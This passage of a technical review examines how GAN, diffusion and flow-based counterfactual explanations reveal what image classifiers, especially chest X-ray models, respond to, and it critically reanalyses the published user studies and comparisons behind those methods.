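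This result undermines the flip rate as evidence that an explanation is about a particular classifier. Suppose the two sets of images differ by (1, 2). A classifier-free method will draw that difference, and the resulting image will flip a classifier that uses only the first feature, only the second, or both. If a classifier-guided method produces the same image, the guidance has made no visible difference. The image shows how the classes differ, as the output of a translation GAN trained on labels would, and the classifier's response shows only that it uses some part of that difference.

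Learning which part of the difference matters to the classifier would require adding each part separately and running the classifier each time. The cases where the two methods disagree could also be informative. In 8.6% of the scans, removing the tumour did not flip the prediction. The generator may have left traces of the tumour behind, or the classifier may have been using something the method assigned to the common part.

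The paper presents its method's independence from the classifier as an advantage, because guidance from a classifier can bring that classifier's shortcuts into the image. This independence helps someone who wants to know what a tumour looks like, but an explanation meant for checking the classifier ought to show those shortcuts. The paper also acknowledges that the method can't establish causes and isn't identifiable, meaning that different ways of splitting the codes could fit the same images equally well.

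### Latent moves that act as adversarial examples

The classifier may also be responding to a faint pattern that accompanies the visible attribute, rather than to the attribute itself. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns of this risk when a method accepts any plausible image that flips the classifier's decision, such as the one with the smallest change.

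Zaher and colleagues try to prevent this with their robust measure of distance, which compares images by their features $h_k$ in several layers of a vision model trained to resist adversarial changes. A pattern that barely affects those features counts as a very short move, and one that disturbs them counts as a long one. Their method then looks for a geodesic, the shortest path between two images under this measure:

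1. Encode the input and a real image of the target class, and place a series of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ between them.
2. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes in between to minimise the path's energy,

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\lVert h_k(G(z_{i+1})) - h_k(G(z_i)) \rVert_2^2,$$

   where $w_k$ corrects for the size of each layer and $\delta t = 1/T$.

3. Release the target end and add the classifier's loss, with a weight that grows over time.
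4. At regular intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the input and already has the target label. Make it the new end, and continue.

They compared the result with those of four other latent searches on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. They report the flip rate and a semantic margin, which is positive when the counterfactual lies among real images of the target class in a robust model's feature space.

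| Method | Flip rate | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps with a pixel-distance penalty (REVISE) | 98% | −0.48 |
| Plain gradient steps | 92% | −0.14 |
| Steps adjusted for pixel distances | 96% | 0.03 |
| Steps adjusted for an ordinary classifier's features | 94% | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesics | 95% | 0.74 |

The method with the highest flip rate had the worst margin, so its images usually changed the label without resembling the target class. The measure somewhat favours the geodesics because both rely on robust features. Another table in the paper gives a margin of 0.42 for what appears to be the same default setup, but both figures are far above the others.

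Geodesics make it harder to tell where an attribute comes from. The path begins with a real dog, which has every feature of a dog whether or not the classifier uses it. The robust model then strongly influences which of those features remain as the path gets shorter, while the classifier only has to keep classifying the result as a dog. A convincing muzzle in the final picture may therefore come more from the robust model than from the classifier.

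Another experiment in the paper suggests that the faint patterns are often a property of the classifier. When Zaher and colleagues applied plain gradient steps to a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, a version of the Fréchet inception distance computed with robust features improved from 39.7 to 16.6. The ordinary classifier was therefore responsible for much of the poor quality. A method that always produces a meaningful picture would hide this from an auditor, but showing the plain gradient result next to the geodesic would reveal it.

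The method also depends on a good generator and on images similar to those the robust model was trained on. Zaher and colleagues' robust model was trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so its measure of distance may not suit chest X-rays.

### What each test supports

When a counterfactual X-ray shows both a wider heart and a darker exposure, what an auditor can claim depends on which tests they have run.

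| Result | Claim it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The picture changes when the classifier's weights become random | The picture depends on this classifier | The classifier ignores the heart, the exposure, or both |
| Another classifier gives a different picture with the same generator | The two classifiers respond to different things | The generator shows that difference as the wrong attribute |
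| The explanation reveals exposure after someone plants it as a cue | The method can reveal exposure when a classifier uses it | The original classifier doesn't use exposure |
| Across edits that mix the two changes differently, the score follows exposure and not heart width | The classifier responds to exposure or to something that changes with it | An unmeasured change, or a faint pattern, moves the score |
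| A picture made without the classifier raises the score just as much | The classifier uses some part of the difference between the classes | It uses only the heart, or only the exposure |
| The edited X-ray also resembles abnormal X-rays in a robust model's features | The change is probably more than an adversarial pattern | The robust model or the generator supplied the visible attribute |

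## Do the counterfactuals help people judge a classifier?

Even an accurate counterfactual is useful only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers have measured whether people recognise the attribute in the picture, whether they trust the classifier's predictions, and whether they notice that the classifier is wrong or biased. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. Suppose a classifier relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs. One viewer might see the tube fade in the counterfactual but trust the classifier anyway, because tubes and collapsed lungs often appear together. Another might miss the tube and trust the classifier more because the animation looks impressive.

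### Recognising an attribute

*Explaining in Style* reports a matching test in which each participant saw four animations. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing. One on the right showed that attribute and the other showed a different one, and the participant had to pick the match. The developers compared the top six StylEx attributes for each classifier with six from a baseline, which picks StyleSpace coordinates in an ordinary GAN by their association with the classes.

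Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If people recognise the attribute in a share $r$ of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is $a = r + (1-r)/2$, so $r = 2a - 1$. The last two columns use this formula.

| Classifier | Correct, baseline | Correct, StylEx | Recognised, baseline | Recognised, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 65% | 93% | 30% | 87% |
| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% | 57% | 92% |
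| Perceived age | 85% | 98% | 70% | 97% |
| Leaves | 91% | 92% | 82% | 83% |

The test is limited because people can easily recognise an attribute that has little effect on the classifier. For leaves, people matched the baseline's attributes about as well as those from StylEx, even though the baseline's attributes flipped far fewer of the classifier's predictions.

In a second test, other participants watched four animations of one attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The developers used only faces, cats and dogs, which most people can describe. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top perceived-age attribute. All the descriptions of an attribute had a word in common for all but one of the StylEx attributes, but for fewer than half of the baseline's. The exception was evidently the perceived-age attribute that could be either skin colour or lighting.

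The paper's main text doesn't give the number of participants in either test. Van der Vleuten and colleagues tested 54 people in their replication, who could also tell the attributes apart.

Atad and colleagues asked radiologists at their university hospital whether counterfactual chest X-rays were clinically relevant. As with the leaves, a change can make medical sense even if the classifier ignores it.

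### Predicting the classifier's answer

For *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues gave people the harder task of predicting what a pneumonia classifier would answer. They recruited 122 people online and analysed the responses of 118, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw one kind of explanation, either counterfactuals from the team's adapted CycleGAN or heatmaps from one of two established methods, LIME and LRP. LIME highlights the patches of an image that matter most to the prediction, while LRP traces the prediction back through the network to individual pixels.

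Each participant saw 12 chest X-rays, of which the classifier had judged six correctly and six incorrectly. The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers much better than the LRP group (by 1.47 standard deviations) and the LIME group (by 1.55). They were also better at describing what the classifier responded to, which was cloudiness in the lungs. People who had seen heatmaps often mentioned the abdomen or the spine instead.

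However, the counterfactuals partly revealed the classifier's prediction. The CycleGAN redraws an X-ray towards the class that the classifier did not predict. Participants learned the classifier's prediction after each X-ray, so they could work out that cloudy lungs meant "pneumonia". From then on, if the clouds faded in the counterfactual, the classifier had probably predicted "pneumonia". The heatmaps were much less revealing because they showed only where the evidence for the predicted class was. Testing people on new X-rays without any explanation would show how much they had learned about the classifier.

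The counterfactual group also trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, by 0.58 standard deviations (p = 0.03). The difference from the LIME group was not significant (p = 0.07), but the t-statistic printed beside that result is −0.29, which would give a p-value above 0.7. Either the t-statistic or the p-value is probably a misprint, so it is unclear how close the two groups were.

The classifier misclassified half of the X-rays participants saw, so higher trust isn't clearly a good result. Mertes and colleagues suspect that the LIME group's trust was unjustified, since that group understood the classifier less well. The counterfactual group's trust may have been unjustified too. The study measured whether people could predict the classifier's answers, including its wrong ones, but not whether they could tell which answers were wrong.

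### What radiology residents said they understood

Singla and colleagues tested Progressive Exaggeration on 12 radiology residents. Each resident assessed six X-rays for cardiomegaly, two each with high, middling and low classifier scores. They first saw the classifier's answer alone, then with each of three explanations in random order: a heatmap, a CycleGAN video and a Progressive Exaggeration video. After each, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the system had reached its answer.

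The average rating was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.24 with CycleGAN, 3.31 with the heatmap and 3.72 with Progressive Exaggeration. Only the difference between Progressive Exaggeration and no explanation was statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't establish that Progressive Exaggeration is easier to understand than a heatmap.

The residents' comments also raise doubts about what these ratings measure. Of the 72 comments they made when they saw no explanation, 23 linked a high rating to the classifier being right, or assumed that it reasoned as a radiologist would. One resident assumed that the system simply compared the widths of the heart and chest. A classifier that reached the right answer through a shortcut could get the same rating.

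Residents also chose the most helpful explanation for each X-ray. According to the text, they chose Progressive Exaggeration 57% of the time, but the results table gives 0.24. The table is probably wrong, because 0.24 is the average of the four methods' shares (0.05, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.57), and only the 57% figure comes close to producing the published test statistic. Residents therefore strongly preferred Progressive Exaggeration, although an explanation they prefer may still be misleading.

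Residents commented on changes in density, brightness settings and other features that they considered irrelevant to cardiomegaly. These comments were the closest the study came to finding a fault in the classifier, and Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier could be using such features as shortcuts. But each kind of video drew 17 of these comments, and CycleGAN's training does not use the classifier's response to its pictures. The changes could therefore have come from correlations in the training images, and the residents couldn't tell which network was responsible.

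### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

Cohen and colleagues tested more directly whether people could detect a classifier's errors. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 X-rays that XRV-all had labelled positive for one of six findings. Half of these predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with three ordinary heatmaps and once with Latent Shift's heatmap and video. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

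Ideally, the counterfactuals would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. With Latent Shift, confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 (p = 0.01), while confidence in false ones rose by 0.04 (p = 0.57). Only the first increase was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two increases differ, so these results don't establish that the counterfactuals improved error detection.

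The relevant quantity is the difference between the two increases, $0.15 - 0.04 = 0.11$. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 1.06, and each average covers 240 ratings (120 images and two readers). Treating the ratings as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95^2 + 1.06^2}{240}} \approx 0.09,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.29. The data are compatible with a small improvement in telling correct predictions from false ones, and also with none. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for false positives and write that the results raise concerns about overconfidence. They add that some of the labels may have been wrong.

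The radiologists also never rated the predictions without an explanation, so this comparison wouldn't show whether the heatmaps and the counterfactuals both made them too confident.

A two-page follow-up, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), reports the same experiment with the same two readers. It adds results for individual findings and highlights the two with the largest improvements. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. For atelectasis, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03.

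The follow-up also gives a convincing example of a counterfactual exposing an error. The classifier sometimes misclassified a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, as a mass. The counterfactual shrank the port, which showed the radiologist that the classifier wasn't responding to a mass.

The averages for masses and atelectasis are less convincing than this example. Each finding has only 40 ratings of correct predictions and 40 of false ones. Using the overall standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so even the improvement of 0.40 for masses could be due to chance. Selecting the best two of six findings makes a chance result more likely. Each finding had the same number of images, so the combined result for the other four can be calculated from the published averages. Across those four, which make up two-thirds of the images, the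 counterfactuals seem to have raised readers' confidence slightly, by about 0.1, whether the classifier was right or wrong.

### The chest tube

In written comments, one radiologist said that Latent Shift was more intuitive and usually increased confidence that the classifier was using the same feature a radiologist would, "except for pneumothorax". The other wrote that the classifier did poorly on pneumothorax, both in its predictions and in the pixels highlighted. This reader was sure that it sometimes predicted a pneumothorax "just because there is a chest tube", which the ratings could not capture.

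Auditors hope to find this sort of fault. But the second reader said the problem appeared with both the heatmaps and Latent Shift, so the suspicion can't be credited to the counterfactuals alone. The radiologists may also have suspected a shortcut from the predictions alone. Painting over the tubes and running the classifier again would test the suspicion, much as Singla and colleagues did with pacemakers.

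The first reader also noticed that on two X-rays, the classifier correctly predicted a mass, but the explanation missed some large masses. A rating of confidence in the prediction can't show whether the model reached it for a good reason, so Cohen and colleagues also asked whether the model was looking at the correct feature. But this second rating depends on the explanation being accurate, which the readers couldn't check.

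### Finding a known bias

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could identify the features a classifier used, in a task where the correct answer was known. The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, not a GAN. This network converts an image to a code and back without losing anything. The classifier is the last layer of the same network, so there is no reconstruction gap, and the generator can't omit a cue that the classifier uses.

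The images showed two imaginary block animals that differed in the position of their legs. Sixt and colleagues made the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks correlate with the class, but left the background and posture random. They then changed each attribute alone and measured the effect on the trained classifier. Changing the legs flipped its prediction for 42% of images, while changing the colour flipped it for 7%, the block shape for 4% and the background for 3%. Colour and shape tended to shift the score in a consistent direction, whereas the background's effect was random.

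One group of participants saw rows of counterfactuals, and another saw 50 ordinary images sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. Both groups then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. After exclusions, the counterfactual group had 62 people and the other had 71. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted images |
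|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100% | 86% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82% | 59% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90% | 93% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79% | 96% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71% | 70% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the legs and the colour bias but made them more likely to blame the background. All three differences were significant. A third group, with 59 people, saw automatically discovered concepts and got only 32% right, which is worse than guessing.

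The errors about the background came from tiny changes in it. As measured by a separate network, the background changed by 0.045 along the counterfactuals, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. In their written answers, 21 people said they had noticed the background changing, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. A GAN that entangles attributes could mislead people in the same way, perhaps more often. But editing attributes separately, as StylEx does, might have shown people that changing the background alone had little effect.

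Some participants expected a bias to hold in every image, so when they saw blue animals of both kinds, they decided that colour couldn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. An explanation of how a classifier weighs evidence might prevent this mistake, which has nothing to do with image quality.

Finding a bias may not lead people to reject a model. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. They also criticise tests that only ask people to recognise an attribute, because these tests can't measure what people have learned about the model.

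### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not filled the gap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, covers 11 studies of counterfactuals and other example-based explanations. It calls the *GANterfactual* experiment the strongest evidence and reports that counterfactuals beat both heatmap methods on every measure, including trust, but the difference in trust between counterfactuals and LIME, one of the heatmap methods, was not significant. The review is about clinicians, but almost all the participants in that experiment had no medical experience. Two of the other studies, on contrasting arguments and similar past cases, had 10 and 16 participants.

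In *CausalX-Net* (2025), three neuroradiologists rated counterfactual maps of brain tumours as easier to interpret and more useful than heatmaps, but the network being explained outlines tumours instead of classifying images. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers judged how well generated images matched the regions a classifier attended to, but these images were not counterfactuals. Both studies measure people's opinions of explanations, and neither shows that people became better at finding errors. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work whether clinicians would find their generator-free counterfactuals useful for auditing.

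*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a more promising design. A person compares an image with its counterfactual and decides whether to use the counterfactual to retrain the classifier. A control condition makes this choice at random, to separate the value of good judgement from the value of extra training images. In most of the experiments, however, another network trained on data without the shortcut makes the choice instead of a person.

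The readers in *RoentMod* (2026) only checked whether edited chest X-rays looked realistic and whether the editing had added any disease by mistake. The researchers discarded the images that failed and measured how the classifiers responded to the rest. This division of labour seems sensible, because a radiologist can see an unintended change in an X-ray but not how much a classifier's score depends on it.

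### How many readers would be enough?

People can recognise many of the attributes, and the matching tests measured this well. Ratings of trust and understanding are harder to interpret, because people may give high ratings to a classifier that is wrong or uses a shortcut. The evidence is weakest for error detection, since the main GAN-related test involved only two radiologists and used an autoencoder, and the larger study of known biases used an invertible network.

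For comparison, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of written and visual explanations for chest X-rays, had 85 participants, from medical students to radiology residents. The researchers chose the sample size by running four pilot studies and calculating how many people they needed to detect the expected effects.

A similar calculation is possible for Latent Shift. Suppose the true improvement in telling correct predictions from false ones is the observed 0.11 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, a study would need about

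$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.95^2 + 1.06^2)}{0.11^2} \approx 1{,}300$$

independent ratings of correct predictions and as many of false ones, more than five times the number Cohen and colleagues collected. Showing more X-rays to the same two radiologists wouldn't be enough, because it would only measure those two people more precisely.

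## How do GANs compare with diffusion and flow models for this task?

Nobody seems to have explained the same classifier with StylEx, a diffusion model and a flow model and compared the flip rates, so a researcher choosing a generator in 2026 has to go mostly by the task. A GAN is still a sensible choice for finding unknown cues in a narrow set of images, such as retinal photographs, because StylEx produces separate edits that nobody had to name in advance. A VQ-GAN suits Latent Shift. Diffusion and flow models are better for busy scenes, for realistic edits of everyday photographs, and for testing a cue that someone already suspects.

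### How the newer generators work

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. The standard method for making a counterfactual with one adds enough noise to the original image to erase some of its details, then removes the noise in many small steps while steering the result towards the target class (*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, 2026).

A flow model learns a velocity, which gives the direction and speed of travel from noise towards an image. In training, the program picks random noise $\varepsilon$ and an image code $z$, and takes a point on the straight line between them:

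$$z_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,z.$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $z - \varepsilon$ from that point. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps. Many diffusion and flow models work on an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels, and the decoder converts the final code into an image.

### What a GAN still does better

A GAN decodes an image in one pass, which makes the gradient behind Latent Shift cheap. A flow model that takes $N$ steps of size $\Delta t$ has the Jacobian

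$$J = J_D\,(I + \Delta t\,V_{N-1})\cdots(I + \Delta t\,V_0),$$

where $J_D$ belongs to the decoder and $V_i$ records how the velocity at step $i$ depends on the code. Computing $J^\top g$ means going back through all $N$ steps. This is why Cohen and colleagues chose a VQ-GAN for CT scans.

Differentiating through the whole sequence of generation steps is a practical obstacle, but it can be avoided. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model that takes 20 steps. At each step, it estimates the finished image and computes the classifier's gradient from that estimate, so it doesn't have to differentiate through all 20.

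A GAN's explanations are also easy to repeat, because the same latent code and the same move give the same picture. Methods that add random noise to the original image can give a different counterfactual on a second run. Kelly and colleagues count this randomness among the drawbacks of generative methods in general, though some flow methods avoid it by running the flow backwards to find the noise that matches the original image.

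The strongest argument for using a GAN is StyleSpace, because its coordinates provide thousands of candidate edits without a list of attribute names. The newer methods discussed here either change all the relevant features together or need a person or another model to name the attribute first.

### What the newer generators fix

GANs are hard to train, usually generate only one kind of subject, leave out some objects, and reconstruct real images imperfectly. Diffusion and flow models help most with the first two problems. They train on a fixed regression target instead of by competing with a discriminator, and large pretrained ones can generate almost any everyday scene.

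Diffusion and flow models help less with preserving details of the original image. Zeng and colleagues found that their autoencoder altered parts of the background that should have stayed the same. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* that RadCF, their flow model for X-rays, can't recover any detail that its encoder discards.

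Xing and colleagues also moved a model trained on one hospital collection to another. When they adapted only the flow, unedited copies had an average perceptual error (LPIPS) of 0.092, with visible distortion around the lungs. Adapting the autoencoder too reduced the error to 0.015. These results are a reason to check a pretrained generator's unedited copies before looking at its counterfactuals.

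### StylEx against DiffEx

*Explaining in Diffusion* introduces DiffEx and is the only one of these papers to compare a newer generator with StylEx. DiffEx gives GPT-4 sample images and prompts it for a list of attributes, arranged from broad to specific. A text-to-image diffusion model then edits each attribute, and DiffEx ranks the attributes by their effect on the classifier. It tests specific versions of an attribute, such as different styles of beard, only if the broad version affects the classifier.

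DiffEx works on scenes that would be difficult for a GAN trained on a single subject. Adding a tractor or a dirt road made one classifier more likely to label a place as rural. DiffEx also found that a collar made an animal more likely to be classified as a dog, the kind of shortcut auditors look for.

The paper lists more attributes for DiffEx than for StylEx, for example ten against four for retinal disease. But the two systems explained different classifiers, and StylEx's list contains only the attributes its developers reported. Some of DiffEx's extra entries also aren't visible cues. Its top retinal attribute was "glaucoma", a diagnosis that could involve several changes to the image, so it reveals little about what the classifier responds to.

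In one study, 35 people saw edited images of birds and chose which of four attributes had changed. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with heatmaps. However, DiffEx's participants also saw the name of the attribute, while StylEx's saw only the image. Five of the eight attributes tested, including eye colour and the presence of a crest, don't appear in the paper's list of what StylEx found for birds. The "StylEx" condition may therefore have used DiffEx's images without the labels. If so, the study measured the benefit of adding labels rather than the benefit of using a diffusion model.

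The speed comparison also favours diffusion less than it appears to. *Explaining in Diffusion* reports 16.7 minutes for DiffEx and 30.3 for StylEx. These times evidently exclude StylEx's training, which took about a week. DiffEx tested 200 attributes, or one every five seconds. If StylEx searched several thousand coordinates, as it normally does, it tested each in well under a second.

DiffEx can find only attributes that are on GPT-4's list and that the editor can draw. A word list is likely to miss cues that nobody has thought to describe, such as a scanner's grain. The editor failed to add a mole, a nose ring or large earlobes to a face. In another study, 50 people rated how well the edits left everything else unchanged, and the average was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces.

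### A comparison that includes a GAN

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object to giving the generator a separate encoder, because its codes have no direct connection to the classifier's decision boundary. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier's own last-layer features $z$ as the code. The boundary between two classes is flat in this space, so the method can treat it as a mirror:

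$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{m^\top z + b}{\lVert m\rVert^2}\,m.$$

The vector $m$ is the difference between the two classes' weights, and $b$ is the difference between their constants. At $k = 0.5$ the code reaches the boundary, and at $k = 1$ it reaches its reflection on the other side. The printed formula omits one division by the length of $m$. A decoder turns each $z_k$ into an image.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared Mirror-CFE with C3LT, an earlier method that they ran with a pretrained Progressive GAN. The classifier, a ResNet-50 with 84% accuracy, labeled photos of celebrities by whether their mouths were slightly open. The table gives results for the first image along the path to cross the classifier's decision boundary. Blurring that image tests whether a faint pattern changed the classification.

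| Measure | C3LT with a GAN | Mirror-CFE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 100% | 94% |
| Flip rate after blurring | 81% | 87% |
| Average pixel difference from the original | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID; lower is more realistic) | 35.3 | 8.8 |

The GAN flipped more predictions than Mirror-CFE, but its images were less realistic and further from the originals, and sometimes showed what looked like a different person. Mirror-CFE's decoder also trains against a discriminator, so this isn't evidence against adversarial training. Mirror-CFE's advantage more likely comes from connections that pass fine details from the original directly to the decoder. Without them, its larger images were blurry.

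Using the classifier's own features does not prevent adversarial images either. When Chowdhury and colleagues simply penalised distance from the original, the decoder learned to flip predictions with invisible noise. They replaced that penalty, but they still describe the first blood cell images to cross the classifier's decision boundary as adversarial, along with most of the first clothing images to do so. Visible changes appeared further past the boundary.

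### Comparisons without one

Cao and colleagues compared LeapFactual with two other approaches on handwritten digits. All three used variational autoencoders, and none used a GAN. LeapFactual reached the target class 98.7% of the time, against 94.2% for a generator conditioned on the class and 82.8% for a gradient search. It also changed the digits' area the least.

However, LeapFactual can run on top of a GAN. Its flow moves a latent code towards noise, which removes information about the current class, and then moves it back conditioned on the target class. The method doesn't need the classifier's gradient. Cao and colleagues applied it to the codes of a StyleGAN3 trained on faces, with a classifier that separated smiling faces from others. Of 1,024 faces, 71% had reached the target class after 5 rounds and 99% after 20. But StyleGAN3 had also generated the input faces, so Cao and colleagues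 didn't have to reproduce real photographs.

CLEAR has the best recent results on photographs, but its comparison doesn't include StylEx. For a DenseNet-121 smile classifier, CLEAR flipped 99.6% of predictions with an FID of 2.18. MaskDiME, the strongest diffusion baseline, flipped 99.4% with an FID of 2.51. The two preserved the person's identity equally well, and CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, such as horses and zebras, CLEAR flipped nearly every prediction made by a ResNet-50, though RCSB produced more realistic images.

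Some of CLEAR's realism comes from the original photograph, because the method edits only the region a heatmap marks as important and pastes the original pixels back everywhere else. That region starts from the top 5% of pixels for smiles and 30% for ImageNet. Without the pasting, CLEAR's FID for smiles rises from 2.18 to 3.52. Restricting the edits keeps the background intact but prevents the method from showing a whole-image cue such as exposure. *CounterFlow*, another flow method from 2026, has so far been tested only on handwritten digits and tiny photographs.

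RadCF comes closest to comparing generator families on X-rays, but it also doesn't include a GAN. Xing and colleagues used each model to add or remove a pleural effusion, then checked with a separate classifier whether the edit had worked.

| Generator | Edits that worked | Copying error (LPIPS) | Realism error (KID × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical variational autoencoder | 99% | 0.045 | 12.82 |
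| Diffusion model | 34% | 0.032 | 1.61 |
| Flow model on pixels | 50% | 0.011 | 1.24 |
| RadCF, a flow model on codes | 66% | 0.017 | 0.83 |

KID, like FID, compares generated images with real ones, and a lower score is better. The oldest kind of generator in the table was by far the best at changing the effusion but scored worst on every other measure. Anyone choosing a generator for realism alone would have picked one that failed to make a third of the requested edits.

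### Does a better generator settle whose attribute it is?

A wider range lets explanations show more cues, but even a perfect generator would still show changes that the classifier ignores. Guided diffusion tries to produce images $x$ that are both realistic and likely to get label $y$ from the classifier:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

Let $a$ be heart width and $b$ exposure, and suppose the classifier uses only $a$. Then

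$$p(a, b \mid y) \propto p(a)\,p(y \mid a)\,p(b \mid a).$$

The last factor comes entirely from the generator. If 70% of real X-rays with wide hearts are dark, compared with 30% of other X-rays, widening the heart will also tend to darken the image. The more accurately a generator models the data, the more closely it will reproduce this link. Starting from a partly noised original preserves some of the original exposure, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

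CLEAR makes the generator's influence unusually explicit. At each step, it compares the classifier's push $u$ with the flow's velocity $v$ and weakens any part of $u$ that points against $v$. For example, if $v$ points right and $u$ points one unit left and four units up, CLEAR keeps the whole upward push and about half of the leftward one. This improves the pictures. With the full push, the FID for smiles was 4.47 (lower is better). But the flow's velocity might point against a push toward a cue that is rare in real images, so the method could weaken the evidence an auditor most needs.

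LeapFactual has a "reliable" mode that continues past the classifier's decision boundary to add more features of the target class. Cao and colleagues tested it on a galaxy classifier trained on a fifth of the data. A stronger classifier assigned the target label to 47% of the ordinary counterfactuals and 82% of the reliable ones. Adding the reliable images to the training set raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding the ordinary ones lowered it to 79.7%. The ordinary ones are still more useful for finding out what the weak classifier gets wrong, because they show galaxies that it misclassifies.

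RadCF isn't guided by a classifier, which makes it a good tool for testing one. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong planted links between effusion and the direction of the X-ray beam, then used RadCF to change the apparent direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no planted link to 47% with the strongest. The classifiers' AUCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and didn't clearly reveal this reliance on beam direction.

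Some of the 11% may come from RadCF altering the effusion along with the beam direction, but that can't explain the rise to 47% if the generator stayed the same. The researchers had to suspect beam direction before they could run the test, and a StylEx search could identify it as a candidate.
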